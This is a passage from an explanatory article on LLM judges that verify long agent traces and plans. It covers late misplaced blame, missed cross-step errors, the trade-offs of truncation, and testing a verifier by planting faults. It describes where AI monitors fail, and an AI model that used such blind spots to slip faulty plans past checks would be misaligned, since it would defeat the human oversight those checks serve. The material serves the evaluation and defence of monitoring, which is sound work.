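Judges also tend to place blame too late in a trace. Xia and colleagues found that they often blame agents that retrieve or verify information late in a run, because earlier mistakes first become visible there. The tendency is stronger in longer traces. The judges have some reason to suspect these agents, which are also among the most common true sources of failure. Misplaced blame may not matter for a pass or fail verdict, since a judge that blames the deletion at step 95 and one that blames the missing restore test before it would both reject the migration plan. It does matter when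 an agent has to repair the plan, because removing the deletion would leave the company with two databases and still no evidence that its backup works.

### The difference between reading and checking

An example from Deng and colleagues shows that checking a step can require comparing it with an earlier one. A group of agents had to count the films that appear in both of two top-ten rankings. At step 12, one agent retrieved a table with *Demon Slayer* in tenth place and *Wonder Woman 1984* just below it. At step 16, another agent compared the rankings but put *Wonder Woman 1984* in the top ten and left out *Demon Slayer*. The group answered five instead of the correct six.

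The list of films in step 16 looks plausible on its own, so a verifier finds the error only if it compares the list with the table in step 12. Truncation would remove step 12 and make that comparison impossible. A long window keeps both steps, but the verifier still has to compare them, and a "pass" verdict doesn't show whether it did.

A coverage record shows only which steps the judge received, not whether it checked them. Asking for a written judgement on each step doesn't prove that the judge checked them either, because the judges in AgentProcessBench had to analyse and label every step and still missed errors.

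None of this makes it better to cut the plan. Suppose a verifier catches 90% of faults in an 80-step plan, and a third of all faults in 120-step plans lie after step 80. Stopping at step 80 then catches 60% of the faults. Reading all 120 steps is better as long as the verifier still catches more than 60% of them, so the share it catches could fall by up to a third before stopping early caught more. A fault that involves steps on both sides of the cut, such as the overspending, strengthens the case for reading everything.

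The benchmarks also require judges to name the decisive error in a failed run, which is harder than the company's task of checking whether any restore test comes before the deletion. A judge that names the wrong step may still reject the plan, so the 17.2% for long traces doesn't mean that a verifier would pass 83% of faulty plans. These studies don't measure how often a judge passes a long plan that breaks an explicit rule, and none of them tested GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5.

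The company can measure this for its own verifier by planting faults, much as Who&When Pro did. It takes old plans known to be sound and removes a restore test from one, a revocation from another, and so on, varying the positions of the affected steps and the distances between them. Mixing in unaltered plans shows whether the verifier rejects everything. If the verifier catches all 30 faults planted in the last third of the plans, that is fairly good evidence that it checks the end, since a verifier that missed 10% of such faults would have only a 4% chance of catching them all. To rule out a miss rate of 1% with the same confidence, the company would need to plant about 300 faults, and the result would apply only to faults like those.
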